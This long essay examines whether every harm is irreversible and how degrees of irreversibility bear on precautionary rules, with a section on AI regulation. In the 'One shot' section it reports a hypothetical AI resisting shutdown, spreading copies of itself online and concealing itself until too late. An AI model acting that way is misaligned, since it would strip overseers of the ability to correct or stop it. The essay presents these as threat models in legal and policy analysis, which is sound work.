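# Is Every Harm Irreversible? Degrees of Irreversibility and the Case for Special Caution about AI

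## What irreversibility does in precautionary rules

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Lawmakers began adopting the idea in the 1980s, partly out of regret over harms they had acted on too late. Asbestos is a standard example. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. No single version is generally accepted, and some philosophers prefer to speak of precautionary principles in the plural. Most versions name a kind of harm, a degree of uncertainty about it and a measure to take.

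Many precautionary rules also give special standing to irreversible harm, which in ordinary speech means harm that nobody can undo. The reason is that people who can repair a mistake later can carry on and see what happens, while those who can't have to act before the evidence is complete or accept that they may never get the chance to act.

### The wording of Rio and the climate convention

The best-known text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. Article 3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*), from the same year, has the same phrase about serious or irreversible damage, but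 it uses a milder "should not" where Principle 15 has "shall not", and its clause on keeping costs down is longer.

Neither text requires a state to do anything in particular. Each rules out one excuse for delay when the threatened damage is "serious or irreversible". In 1998 some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread Conference and wrote a principle without that condition. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A principle this broad is open to the objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the common ones, that precaution is paralysing, because a ban on a new drug threatens the health of patients who need it, just as the drug may threaten the health of those who take it. The Rio condition keeps the principle from applying to most everyday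 choices, provided that those choices threaten neither serious nor irreversible damage. But because the condition says "or", damage that is irreversible but small meets it as written. Neither Principle 15 nor Article 3 defines "irreversible".

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) lists several other uses of irreversibility in American law. A San Francisco ordinance follows Rio closely and extends it to damage to people. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts have insisted that agencies write this assessment before making the commitments. Under the Act, irreversibility triggers a duty to think and to publish, and an agency that has done both may go ahead.

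### Two precautionary principles

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has tried to replace this loose language with a rule that regulators could apply. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible loss but are unsure of its timing, size and likelihood should give something up now, not necessarily money, to keep the ability to prevent it later. His main example is early action on climate change, where some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries. Regulators following the principle would "act, then learn", rather than "wait and learn" as cautious officials naturally do. The principle rests on option value, the extra worth of a choice that one can still change once one knows more.

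The companion rule is the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that regulators who face a possible catastrophe have good reason to protect people against the worst that could happen. A regulator who follows the rule has to identify the worst case and guard against it, even if its probability is unknown. Sunstein gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and pay off in the distant future. Third, risk, where one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where one cannot.

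Two of those grounds correct for error, since they would bring a careless government up to the level of care that an ordinary calculation already recommends. Only the appeal to uncertainty could justify more care than that. The catastrophe principle also does not depend on irreversibility. A terrible famine might satisfy it even if the country recovers in twenty years. The loss of an obscure beetle species would satisfy the irreversibility principle, though it would be far from a catastrophe.

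### Three meanings of special caution

Special caution here means taking more precaution than the expected size of a harm alone would justify, or taking precautions on weaker evidence than regulators usually require. Writers who call for it can mean quite different things.

Precautionary rules may call for what Sunstein terms an "irreversibility premium", a willingness to spend more on precautions or preparation to avoid irreversible harm. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a written account of how an AI model should behave, goes further. Where consequences may be irreversible, it says the model should "accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for a reduction in variance", on the ground that missed opportunities usually return and catastrophic errors stay. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well justify Sunstein's regulator in paying for flexibility, whereas the specification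 accepts a loss on average in exchange for safety.

Another demand is that regulators act on less evidence than they would normally want. This is the natural reading of Rio, and it does not specify how much to spend. In statistical terms, it means preferring false alarms to missed dangers. Toxicologists routinely do this by taking the dose that experiments have found acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, to get a dose they will accept for people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Holm object that anyone who systematically discounts evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs about the world. John replies that regulation mainly aims to avoid harm, while ordinary science aims at the truth. The reply seems right for the toxicology case, because dividing by 100 sets a permitted dose without committing anyone to a belief about the substance.

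Finally, special caution can mean giving the worst case extra weight in the decision. The limiting case is maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Taken neat it gives strange advice. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, for the sake of a single point in the bad case, and would do so even if the good case had a probability of 99 per cent. Gardiner, a defender of the rule, therefore confines it to situations that meet four conditions:

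- knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure;
- the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Irreversibility is not on the list. It can enter only as one reason among others for calling an outcome unacceptable.

A worst-case rule can even recommend against trying to prevent a permanent loss. Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for poorly understood reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be needless because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail, and in every case it does some harm to the animals that drink there. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the worst result of treatment is −17, a dead lake and sick animals, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin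 therefore recommends doing nothing, and Hansson defends that as the precautionary choice. Minimax regret instead compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The shortfall is at most 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treating the lake. Someone who mainly wants to keep the lake alive has reason to prefer minimax regret, although people usually associate maximin with precaution.

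### One shot

Advocates of strict AI regulation rely heavily on irreversibility because the outcomes they fear most seem to allow no second attempt. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that climate change and biodiversity loss leave some margin for error, but that with advanced AI "we may have only one shot at getting this right".

The three law professors reach this conclusion by sorting the possible futures of a very powerful AI by whether people keep control of it and whether it is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. People can correct a misaligned system's harmful behaviour only while they control it. Shutting it down might not help, since the system could resist being switched off, spread copies of itself across the internet, conceal itself until it is too late, or be so much a part of the power grid and the financial system that a shutdown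 would do ruinous damage. Druzin and colleagues allow that a shutdown may still succeed, but argue that nobody can guarantee it.

In the fourth box of their scheme, people lose control of an AI that goes on serving human welfare. Druzin and colleagues call this far from ideal, because it would strip humanity of much of its agency, but they do not count it as a catastrophe. Their worst case also involves losing control, but it is the worst because the harm is both enormous and impossible to correct. The "one shot" phrase covers only the impossibility of correction.

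*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a catastrophe, even one on the scale of civilization, from an existential outcome, which must also be permanent. Several barriers lie between a dangerous capability and irreversible harm. Developers may never deploy the system, its permissions may limit what it can do, or people may contain a failure once it starts. Even after a widespread catastrophe, enough people, knowledge and infrastructure may remain for a future worth having. The paper also allows for gradual, permanent disempowerment without any single disaster, in which case there might be no obvious last moment to act.

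Some advocates would accept very large sacrifices on this ground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against building AI that far surpasses human abilities, with restrictions on research and a halt that might last decades. It argues that states should set conservative limits now rather than wait and pause later, because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. It also argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate states. Multiplying that probability by the size of the harm would already justify a great deal of precaution. The further appeal to irreversibility matters most to people who think the probability is far smaller, or that nobody can estimate it.

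### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues go on to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI, even though no treaty deals with that risk. Their argument depends on the precautionary principle applying outside environmental law. They hold that it has become a general principle of international law, citing agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Some authorities in their own footnotes disagree. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) observed in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

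Next they argue that AI meets the threshold set in Rio and the climate convention. In their view, the alarm among so many leading experts shows that "threats of serious or irreversible damage" exist, so disagreement among scientists is no excuse for inaction. They compare this to the position of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the evidence on climate change was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told the other delegates that these states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Special caution here means acting on weaker evidence.

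It is harder to settle whether the principle requires states to take precautions, as the strong reading holds, or only permits them to. In support of the strong reading, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found in 2011 that a state's duty of care extends to cases where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues find a second basis for a duty to act in human rights law, where the right to life places positive duties on states and courts can already hear complaints. On the weaker reading, a government that restricted an AI product could invoke the principle against a trading partner's complaint. The WTO's Appellate Body similarly accepted in a 2001 asbestos dispute that states may rely on respected minority scientific opinion. The weaker reading is better supported, because the strong one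 has to extend a ruling about seabed contractors to software.

Druzin and colleagues would also place the burden of proof on AI developers and keep products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". They concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to infer from a precautionary approach that the burden of proof should shift in this way. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out every large model now on sale. Under a more workable version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers would have to show safety up to a set threshold.

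Critics such as John McGinnis answer that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger is speculative, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" in the Rio text means the cheapest way to reach a goal, and that the goal need not pass a cost-benefit test. They add that Sunstein, whom McGinnis cites against precaution, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is potentially catastrophic and no probability can be assigned to it. This is a fair reading of Sunstein, but it relies on the catastrophe principle. Their argument starts with damage that is "serious or irreversible" and ends with damage that is catastrophic, and it is persuasive mostly because of the size of the harm.

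The legal usage of "irreversible" is much broader than "one shot" suggests. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in meat, the WTO's Appellate Body gave "life-terminating" damage to health as an example of irreversible harm. That description covers both a single fatal accident with a self-driving car and the extinction of humanity. Sunstein raises an even broader point, which may be called the every-harm objection, that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way. If the rules rely on that sense, they require special caution about everything, including the losses that precaution itself brings. To select some harms and not all, they need a narrower meaning of "irreversible".

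## The argument that every harm is irreversible, and the replies

The every-harm objection takes up only a few sentences of Sunstein's article, and he does not set it out formally. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A harm is irreversible if it takes away something that nobody can ever bring back.
2. Every harm takes away something that nobody can ever bring back, if only the time during which it happened.
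3. Every harm is therefore irreversible.
4. A feature that all harms share cannot distinguish the harms that deserve special caution from the rest.
5. Irreversibility therefore cannot distinguish the harms that deserve special caution.

Sunstein accepts the third step "in an intelligible sense" but not the fifth. He keeps his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and looks for a narrower meaning of "irreversible." The difficulty also arises outside environmental questions. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, raises it for public health and medical practice. On nuclear disarmament, *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* asks whether irreversibility is a distinct concept or a superfluous one.

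Two of the steps are open to attack, and most of the replies target one of them. Step 4 overlooks that irreversibility may come in degrees. Everyone has some height, but we can still distinguish tall people from short ones. Step 1 sets a very low bar, because it counts a harm as irreversible if any aspect of it, however unimportant, is beyond recovery.

### Lost time, lost things and entropy

The simplest reason for step 2 is that time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, Jones can never spend that afternoon working. If a drilling project in Alaska starts five years late, the oil is still in the ground, but nobody can go back and use it when it would otherwise have been available. Sunstein also gives the examples of a couple's July holiday in Greece; a marriage that ends in an easy divorce, since the two will still have been married for that time; and a new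 highway in upstate New York, which the government can remove later but which will still have taken up the land in May.

Several of these are not harms. In the Alaskan case the loss comes from delay, so an environmental review that held up the drilling would itself cause an irreversible loss. Lost time therefore gives no general reason to prefer caution. But lost time is not always trivial. An oil company can measure the cost of a five-year delay in money, while someone who spends ten years in prison for another person's crime has lost years that neither release nor compensation can return.

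Another argument rests on the identity of the thing destroyed. Sunstein observes that the death of any living creature is irreversible, and so is the destruction of a rock or a refrigerator. Even if a shop delivers a new refrigerator within the hour, it is a different refrigerator. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, use the example of escargot tongs, which diners use to grip snails in their shells. Someone who breaks a friend's tongs and buys new ones has not strictly undone the breakage.

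With a kitchen utensil this is a quibble, but people do sometimes mourn a particular thing. The poet Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote a lament for a row of poplars cut down beside the Thames near Oxford. Westeren (2025) notes in *Preserving value in the face of climate change* that people have replanted the poplars twice since then, and that majestic trees stand by the river today. Westeren concludes that Hopkins was wrong to think the loss was permanent, but asks whether some value was still lost with the original trees. The answer depends on whether Hopkins lost a row of poplars or those particular trees, which the facts about replanting do not settle.

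The third ground comes from physics. In thermodynamics, the study of heat and energy, a process is irreversible if nothing can return both the system and everything around it to their starting states. Every real process is irreversible in this sense because it involves some friction or flow of heat from hot to cold, which increases total entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Even refreezing a melted ice cube doesn't reverse the melting by this standard, because the freezer uses electricity and warms the kitchen.

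People often conflate the thermodynamic argument with the one about lost time, but the two are independent. A frictionless pendulum would be thermodynamically reversible because it returns to exactly the state it started from, yet yesterday's swing could no more be recovered than Jones's afternoon. The thermodynamic argument is also the least relevant to precaution, because people who want the ice back don't care about the entropy of the kitchen.

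### The mirror image

Pols and Romijn also write that in another sense "no change is irreversible", because with enough time, energy and resources people can in principle undo the effects of any change. They cite Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001) for the conflict between the two claims. If both claims hold, "irreversible" applies to everything in one sense and to nothing in another, and a precautionary rule that uses the word could require anything or nothing.

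The opposite claim, that every harm is reversible, is the weaker of the two. Death is the obvious counterexample, unless a new person can count as undoing the loss of someone who has died. Pols and Romijn reject that idea, writing that the birth of one baby does not reverse the murder of another. Extinction raises a similar difficulty. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, notes that some biologists define a species as a historical lineage. On this definition, a species whose line has ended is extinct forever, even if a laboratory later produces an exact copy of one of its members. No amount of energy could reverse the extinction, because the definition rules it out.

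The opposite claim, that harms can be reversed, is roughly true of many other changes, which makes it tempting. Sunstein says that people can restore lost forests at a cost, and he suggests placing changes on a continuum by how much reversal would cost rather than asking whether it is possible. Someone who wants to cut down a forest can then say that a future generation could always restore it. This argument leaves out who would pay and how long the people who depend on the forest would have to wait.

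The two arguments make opposite mistakes about what counts as reversing a harm. The every-harm objection requires everything to return, including the date and the individual object. The opposite argument accepts any rough equivalent, whatever it takes and however long. Ordinary speakers use neither standard. They say that a broken leg has healed, although the bone is not exactly as it was, and that an amputated leg is gone, even if surgery might be able to restore it in a thousand years.

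### Irreversible under which description?

Sunstein himself replies that whether an act is irreversible "depends on how it is characterized". The highway is irreversible if one describes it as the use of that land in May, but reversible if one describes it as a road across the land, which the government can tear up. Any act becomes irreversible by definition if one describes it narrowly enough.

The examples of tennis and refrigerators establish that every harm is irreversible under some description. Applying a precautionary rule, however, requires knowing whether a harm is irreversible under the particular description that picks out what was bad about it. The first claim does not imply that every harm is irreversible under that description, just as the fact that every town is far from some hospital does not imply that every town is far from its nearest one.

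A scratch on a car door is irreversible if it is described as the loss of the original paint. But the owner minds that the car looks damaged and may rust, and a garage can fix that in a day. For a murder, the description that matters is the loss of that person's life, which nobody can reverse. A sensible rule would therefore count only the murder as irreversible, although both harms pass the test in step 1.

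The reply refutes the argument as it stands, but it gives no method for finding *d*\*. For environmental harms, Sunstein suggests that people who worry about irreversibility mean something like a large-scale alteration that brings permanent or nearly permanent changes. This is a plausible account of what environmentalists have in mind, but it does not carry over to medicine, where a harm may affect only one patient. The term "large-scale" also adds the size of the harm to its permanence. Size is included because permanence alone is not enough to justify special precautions. Sunstein notes that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly calls for them. Cases like this lead him to consider the amplifier view, on which irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm larger.

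A later formulation has a similar gap. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) calls some losses irreparable in the sense that nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or that whatever can be done "is not enough". This is an improvement because it allows for partial repair, but "enough" requires a standard and someone to apply it. Sunstein adds that outsiders may never know whether the standard has been met.

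### Three senses of the word, and a river full of trout

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes meanings of the word "irreversible" rather than descriptions of the act. He identifies a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and explains what kind of thing each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also partly evaluative.

Once these senses are distinguished, the every-harm objection seems to equivocate between them. "Every harm is irreversible" is true in the thermodynamic sense. But the Rio Declaration is concerned with damage to the environment, and it presumably uses "irreversible" in a sense closer to a doctor's. A doctor who tells a patient that nerve damage is irreversible means that no treatment will bring back the feeling in the hand. In that sense many harms are reversible, including most broken bones and most infections.

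The economic sense of irreversibility is less satisfactory. Economists call an investment irreversible when it is a sunk cost, which the investor cannot recover. Sunstein's examples include spending on advertising and, in part, on cars, computers and office equipment, which usually resell for much less than they cost. This definition excludes some things, such as opening a bank account or buying a bond, and it allows for degrees, since a firm that can resell a van for four-fifths of its price has sunk only a fifth. But it still covers most of what any business does in an ordinary week, so a rule requiring special caution about every sunk cost would be nearly as indiscriminate as one requiring it about every lost afternoon.

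The medical sense is closer to what the rules need, but it seems to contain a judgement about which state counts as recovery. A doctor who calls an injury irreversible means that the patient cannot return to their earlier health, or to normal health. People broadly agree on what that is for a human body, but they may not for a river. In a 2002 paper that Persson discusses, Manson imagines an official who must decide whether to dam a river. The dam will kill all the native trout, but people can later remove it and restock the river with trout from elsewhere. Is the effect irreversible?

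Persson answers that whether the effect is irreversible depends on the value at stake. It is irreversible if people value the native trout, but it might not be if they value having some kind of trout in the river, or fish to eat or sell. He therefore proposes that precautionary rules define "irreversible" in relation to that value and to what is practically possible in the situation. He also holds that it is up to the stakeholders to say which value is at stake, and that neither science nor a decision principle can answer that for them.

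This reply goes further than Sunstein's because it derives the description *d*\* from people's reasons for objecting to the loss. It also allows for conflict. An angler and a conservationist may want different things from the same river, and the dam will then be reversible with respect to one value and irreversible with respect to the other. They disagree about what the river is for, and officials have to settle such disagreements anyway. The word "irreversible" still has a clear meaning, because both people can agree on every fact about the fish and each can say precisely what would count as getting back what was lost.

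### Irreversible for whom?

Pols and Romijn develop the same thought differently. They hold that a change is always reversible or irreversible for a certain party, and that how reversible it is depends on that party's capacities, values and resources. This view may be called relational reversibility. Their main example is a farming community whose fertile soil is eroding fast. The farmers' well-being depends on whether they can get the soil back within a human timescale, not on whether the erosion is physically reversible or the soil would form again over geological time.

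This answers both the objection and its opposite. For a given party, most changes fall on a scale between fully reversible and fully irreversible. The scale need not be smooth. Pols and Romijn describe tipping points at which reversal becomes much harder, for instance when individuals can no longer repair the damage and the community has to step in. They are most concerned with a later point, when the community itself lacks the time or resources to reverse the change, although a national government or an international organisation might still do so with money or technology.

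On this approach, unlike a purely physical account, the same flood may be reversible for a rich town and irreversible for a poor one. A community that suffers a lasting financial setback will also find other harms harder to reverse because it can afford less, even though those harms are no larger than before. Pols and Romijn developed the account with such communities in mind, and apply it to how two biofuel producers in Tanzania acquired land.

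If the affected party's values decide whether a loss is irreversible, anyone could make a loss irreversible by refusing every substitute. Pols and Romijn partly guard against this. In their definition, an irreversible harm to a community involves losing something that the community considers hard to substitute and also "has reason to value". The second condition lets an outsider ask for the reason. A community that wants its ancestral graves left where they are can give one, but an owner of escargot tongs who rejects an identical new pair will find it harder, since most people value such tongs only for what they do.

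A more serious difficulty is deciding whose resources to count. A ministry could declare the farmers' loss reversible because the state could pay for new topsoil, and then never pay for it. Pols and Romijn avoid this problem by placing the important threshold at what the community can do for itself, but they then have to call some losses irreversible that a willing government could repair quite cheaply. It seems better to consider both possibilities. The loss may be irreversible for the farmers acting alone but reversible with help, and a decision-maker needs to know how likely that help is. In some cases, the best response to an irreversible harm may then be a promise of money rather than a ban.

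### How researchers use the word

These distinctions matter more because scientists who call a change irreversible often don't explain what they mean. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantive use of "irreversibility" or "reversibility", all published between 1997 and 2023. Only about a quarter of the 91 gave a definition, although more than half used one of the concepts as a key criterion or category in their research.

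Despite the missing definitions, authors tied the terms to decades, centuries or millennia in 55 per cent of the articles. Nearly a fifth of the articles gave an unclear timescale or none, or used only words such as "permanent" or "on human timescales". Climate and Earth system researchers tended to be more exact than ecologists. Even exact timescales can differ widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that reverses after three centuries is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one.

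Buhr and colleagues find two senses of "irreversible" in this literature. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible in relation to human concerns, for example because it will last longer than any human timescale, even if it might reverse later. In the categorical sense, reversal is impossible, either technically or by the nature of the thing. Their examples of the categorical sense are extinction, total collapse and heavy pollution of water. Water pollution looks out of place, since cleaning it up is often a question of time and money. Its inclusion suggests how easily researchers treat "very hard to reverse" as "impossible to reverse".

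The relational view can connect the two senses by defining a categorically irreversible change as one that no party could reverse, over any length of time and with any budget. Categorical irreversibility is then the far end of the relative scale and needs no separate concept. Human extinction would belong there, as would the death of a single person.

The choice of word also varies with the kind of research. Among the articles on large shifts in ecosystems and the climate, the reviewers counted a focus on irreversibility 75 times and on reversibility 25 times. In work on interventions such as restoring ecosystems or removing carbon dioxide from the air, reversibility was the more common focus. The difference may reflect the subject matter, but Buhr and colleagues warn that calling a change reversible or irreversible can affect how willing people are to pay to prevent it. Readers of either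 literature therefore have reason to ask which standard the author used.

### Definitions that let trivial losses in

Some philosophers have looked for a better general definition of irreversibility. Jodoin offers one approach in *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development* (2024). In *Irreversible loss* (2022), the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann responds to the objection that the notion is empty because all processes are in a certain sense irreversible, and he proposes a conception meant to avoid this problem. He also gives three reasons for trying to avoid some irreversible losses: a prudent wish to keep options open, people's concern for goods that will outlast them, and possible duties to future generations.

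In the talk *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) compares the loss of the Great Barrier Reef with the filling-in of a local pond. The loss of the pond may be just as irreversible, yet people worry far more about the reef. Spiekermann infers that explaining why irreversible losses are bad requires a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations.

This suggests that critics sometimes ask too much of a definition. A definition of irreversibility only has to distinguish a pond that is gone for good from one that will refill after the next rain. It doesn't have to pick out all and only the harms that deserve special caution, so the pond doesn't refute a definition that counts its loss as irreversible. A loss can be irreversible without being important, and some irreversible changes are even welcome. Pols and Romijn give education as an example. Whether anyone should spend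 money to save the pond is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the pond is worth.

### Five things to specify

For practical purposes the replies can be turned into a short form to fill in. Someone who calls a harm irreversible should be ready to state:

- the baseline, or the state to which things would have to return;
- the respect in which they would have to return to it, such as the same trout or just some trout;
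- the affected party, for whom the change is or is not reversible;
- the time horizon within which the return would have to happen;
- the budget of money, effort and other resources available for it.

The baseline needs the most care, because some baselines would require restoring lost time. The baseline could be the state of things before the harm, or the state they would have reached without it. Westeren reports the philosopher Adam Slavny's distinction between two ways of compensating a loss. Negating it leaves the victim in the same situation as if the loss had never occurred, and counterbalancing it leaves the victim equally well off in some other way. If reversal required negating a loss in every detail, including what happened in the meantime, then every harm that lasted even a minute would be irreversible, and the every-harm objection would be right. A usable baseline therefore has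 to be something that can exist again later, such as a healthy hand or a working fishery.

Suppose a country's health service uses an AI system to read all its X-rays and scans, and stops training radiologists, the doctors who interpret them. Ten years later, the service discovers that the system misses one kind of tumour. Few people are left who could read the scans instead. The harm is the loss of that ability, and one can describe it in two ways.

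| To specify | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Enough radiologists to read the country's scans, as before the change | The same |
| Respect | Competent reading by people, whoever they are | The same |
| Affected party | The health ministry | A patient with a tumour that the system has missed |
| Time horizon | Fifteen years | One year |
| Budget | Public money to train a new generation and recruit abroad | The patient's own savings |

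Both columns may be true at once, since the ministry can rebuild the profession but the patient cannot wait for it to do so. Even for the ministry, the answer could depend on how much time it has, because a radiologist needs years of specialist training after medical school. A ministry with only one year would have to hire abroad, which might work well unless other countries had made the same change and were also short of radiologists. Whether one party can reverse a harm therefore depends partly on what others have done.

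Under yet another description the harm is irreversible for everybody. The ten years will not return, and neither will the original team of radiologists, many of whom will have retired or died. Those facts are enough for step 3 of the objection, but they do not matter to the ministry's decision. People objected to the change because patients might go without a competent reading, not because it would break up that particular team. If a patient dies of a missed tumour, however, the harm is the loss of that particular person, and later population growth does not undo it.

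The five entries settle the answer, so people with a stake in it have a motive to choose entries that favor them. The company that sells the system will prefer a long horizon and a public budget, while its opponents will prefer a short horizon and the poorest patient's budget. A regulator can limit this by deriving the entries from the purpose of the rule and fixing them before anyone has worked out which answer they give. If the rule is meant to protect patients, the patient's horizon has to count, regardless of what the ministry could do in fifteen years. The budget should also be money that somebody has committed, because patients have little reason to regard the loss as reversible if the ministry could afford to rebuild the profession but has set nothing aside for it.

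## Restoration cost and time to recovery

People can grade irreversibility by two things they can measure, restoration cost and recovery time. Restoration cost is the money, effort and other goods needed to bring back what was lost. Recovery time is how long the return to the baseline takes, with or without help.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) connects restoration cost with time to recovery. It defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's function, and treats it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, how much it would cost to revoke them, and how far something else could replace what was lost. Once people have agreed on what counts as a substitute, they can measure how revocable an action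 is by its revoking cost, Verbruggen's term for restoration cost.

Suppose a government department replaces its old software with an AI system from an outside supplier. While the old software is still running, switching back takes an afternoon. Once the department has dismissed the programmers who understood it, switching back takes months and a lot of money. If the supplier then goes bankrupt and the only copy of the department's records disappears with it, the department may be unable to recover them at any price.

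Verbruggen adds that revoking costs depend on time. Restoration therefore has a different cost for each deadline, and anyone who quotes a single figure has assumed a deadline, even if they don't state it. A city can usually replace a collapsed bridge more cheaply in three years than in three months, and could not replace it by tomorrow at any price.

### Getting out and putting right

Economists can also measure sunk cost, which is what they mean by irreversibility. Barham and Chavas define it as the value of the original investment, minus depreciation, minus the asset's salvage value, which is what the investor can get by selling or transferring it. If a firm buys computer chips for 100, uses up 40 of their value over two years and then sells them for 45, the sunk cost is 15. The 40 doesn't count because the firm had the use of it. Salvage value is low when an asset suits only one site,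 firm or industry, as a blast furnace suits only steelmakers.

Sunk cost measures what an investor loses by pulling out, not the investment's effects on anyone else. A company that clears a forest, builds a warehouse there and sells the site for as much as it spent has no sunk cost, even though the forest is gone.

*Reversal Costs* (Mielniczuk and Pi, 2016) uses a broader term, "reversal costs", for the cost of undoing a decision. This can differ greatly from the cost of undoing the decision's effects. A developer that has published an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can reverse the decision within minutes by taking down the download page, but it has no practical way to find and delete all the copies on other people's computers. Restoration cost is the relevant figure for precaution against harm to other people, because a low sunk cost or a low exit cost shows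 only that the decision-maker can withdraw.

### The cost of a slow repair

Restoration cost alone can rank repairs in the wrong order. Suppose an accident destroys a service worth 100 a year to its users. Engineers can restore it in one year for 40 or in five years for 15.

| | One-year repair | Five-year repair |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration cost | 40 | 15 |
| Service lost in the meantime | 100 | 500 |
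| Total loss | 140 | 515 |

Judged by restoration cost alone, the harm looks less serious with the slow repair, which costs less than half as much as the fast one. But the slow repair saves only 25 on the work, while users lose 400 more in service. It is the better choice only if the service is worth less than 6.25 a year. At that value, the repair and the lost service together come to 46.25 under either option.

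The table assumes that the service stays at zero until the work is finished. If it returned evenly over the period, the interim losses would halve and the totals would be 90 and 265. The fast repair would still be much better. In both versions most of the loss comes from waiting, as it probably does for any valuable service that engineers can rebuild cheaply but slowly.

A regulator who grades harms by restoration cost has to set a deadline for the restoration first, or include the losses that occur before it is complete. Otherwise the company that caused the damage can quote the price of the slowest repair and call the harm cheap to reverse.

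### Repairs that nobody makes

Some losses could be repaired but aren't, because the repair would cost more than it returned. Mäler and Fisher model this in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* and call it "irreversibility at a cost". In the simplest economic models of irreversibility, developed land can never be restored. Mäler and Fisher instead allow restoration at a price for each unit restored.

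Suppose a town drains part of a 100-hectare marsh and later learns that it should have drained only 40 hectares. The 41st hectare does a net harm of 1, the 42nd a net harm of 2, and so on up to 60 for the 100th. Restoring a hectare costs 20. If the town drained 55 hectares, even the most harmful one does a net harm of only 15, so the town restores none. If it drained 80, it restores the 20 most harmful, leaving 60 drained, because restoring another would cost as much as it gained. In both cases, the town leaves some land drained that it would not have drained with hindsight.

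As the price of restoration rises, the town leaves a wider range of mistakes uncorrected. At any price above 60 a hectare, it would never restore anything, and the loss of the marsh would be irreversible for practical purposes, although engineers could still flood the land again. In Mäler and Fisher's model, pure irreversibility is the limiting case in which the cost of restoration grows without bound.

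Buhr and colleagues observe that calling an effect "irreversible" may reflect a deliberate judgement by the people involved that it is "too costly to reverse". That judgement depends on how much they value what was damaged as well as on the cost of repair. If two drained marshes were equally easy to restore, one might stay drained only because fewer people care about it.

A loss that nobody repairs may also be small. In the 55-hectare case, the total harm from the excess drainage is 120, and restoring the marsh would cost 300. If the harm had been greater than 300, the town would have gained by paying for the repair. So a party that can pay for a repair loses at most the cost of the repair plus whatever it goes without while waiting. This seems a good reason to be less cautious about harms with a low restoration cost, even if nobody intends to repair them. But this limit holds only when the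 party that suffers the loss also decides on the repair and can pay for it. If the drained marsh floods villages downstream, the town may leave it drained however great the damage.

### Recovery compared with what?

A recovery time is long or short only in comparison with something else. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used two different comparisons. The *Annex II Glossary* (2018) of its fifth assessment report (2014) defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. It gives the timescale of interest as "centennial to millennial". *Annex I*, the glossary of the sixth report, drops the comparison with how long the damage took and defines the state as irreversible if natural recovery takes "substantially longer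 than the time scale of interest".

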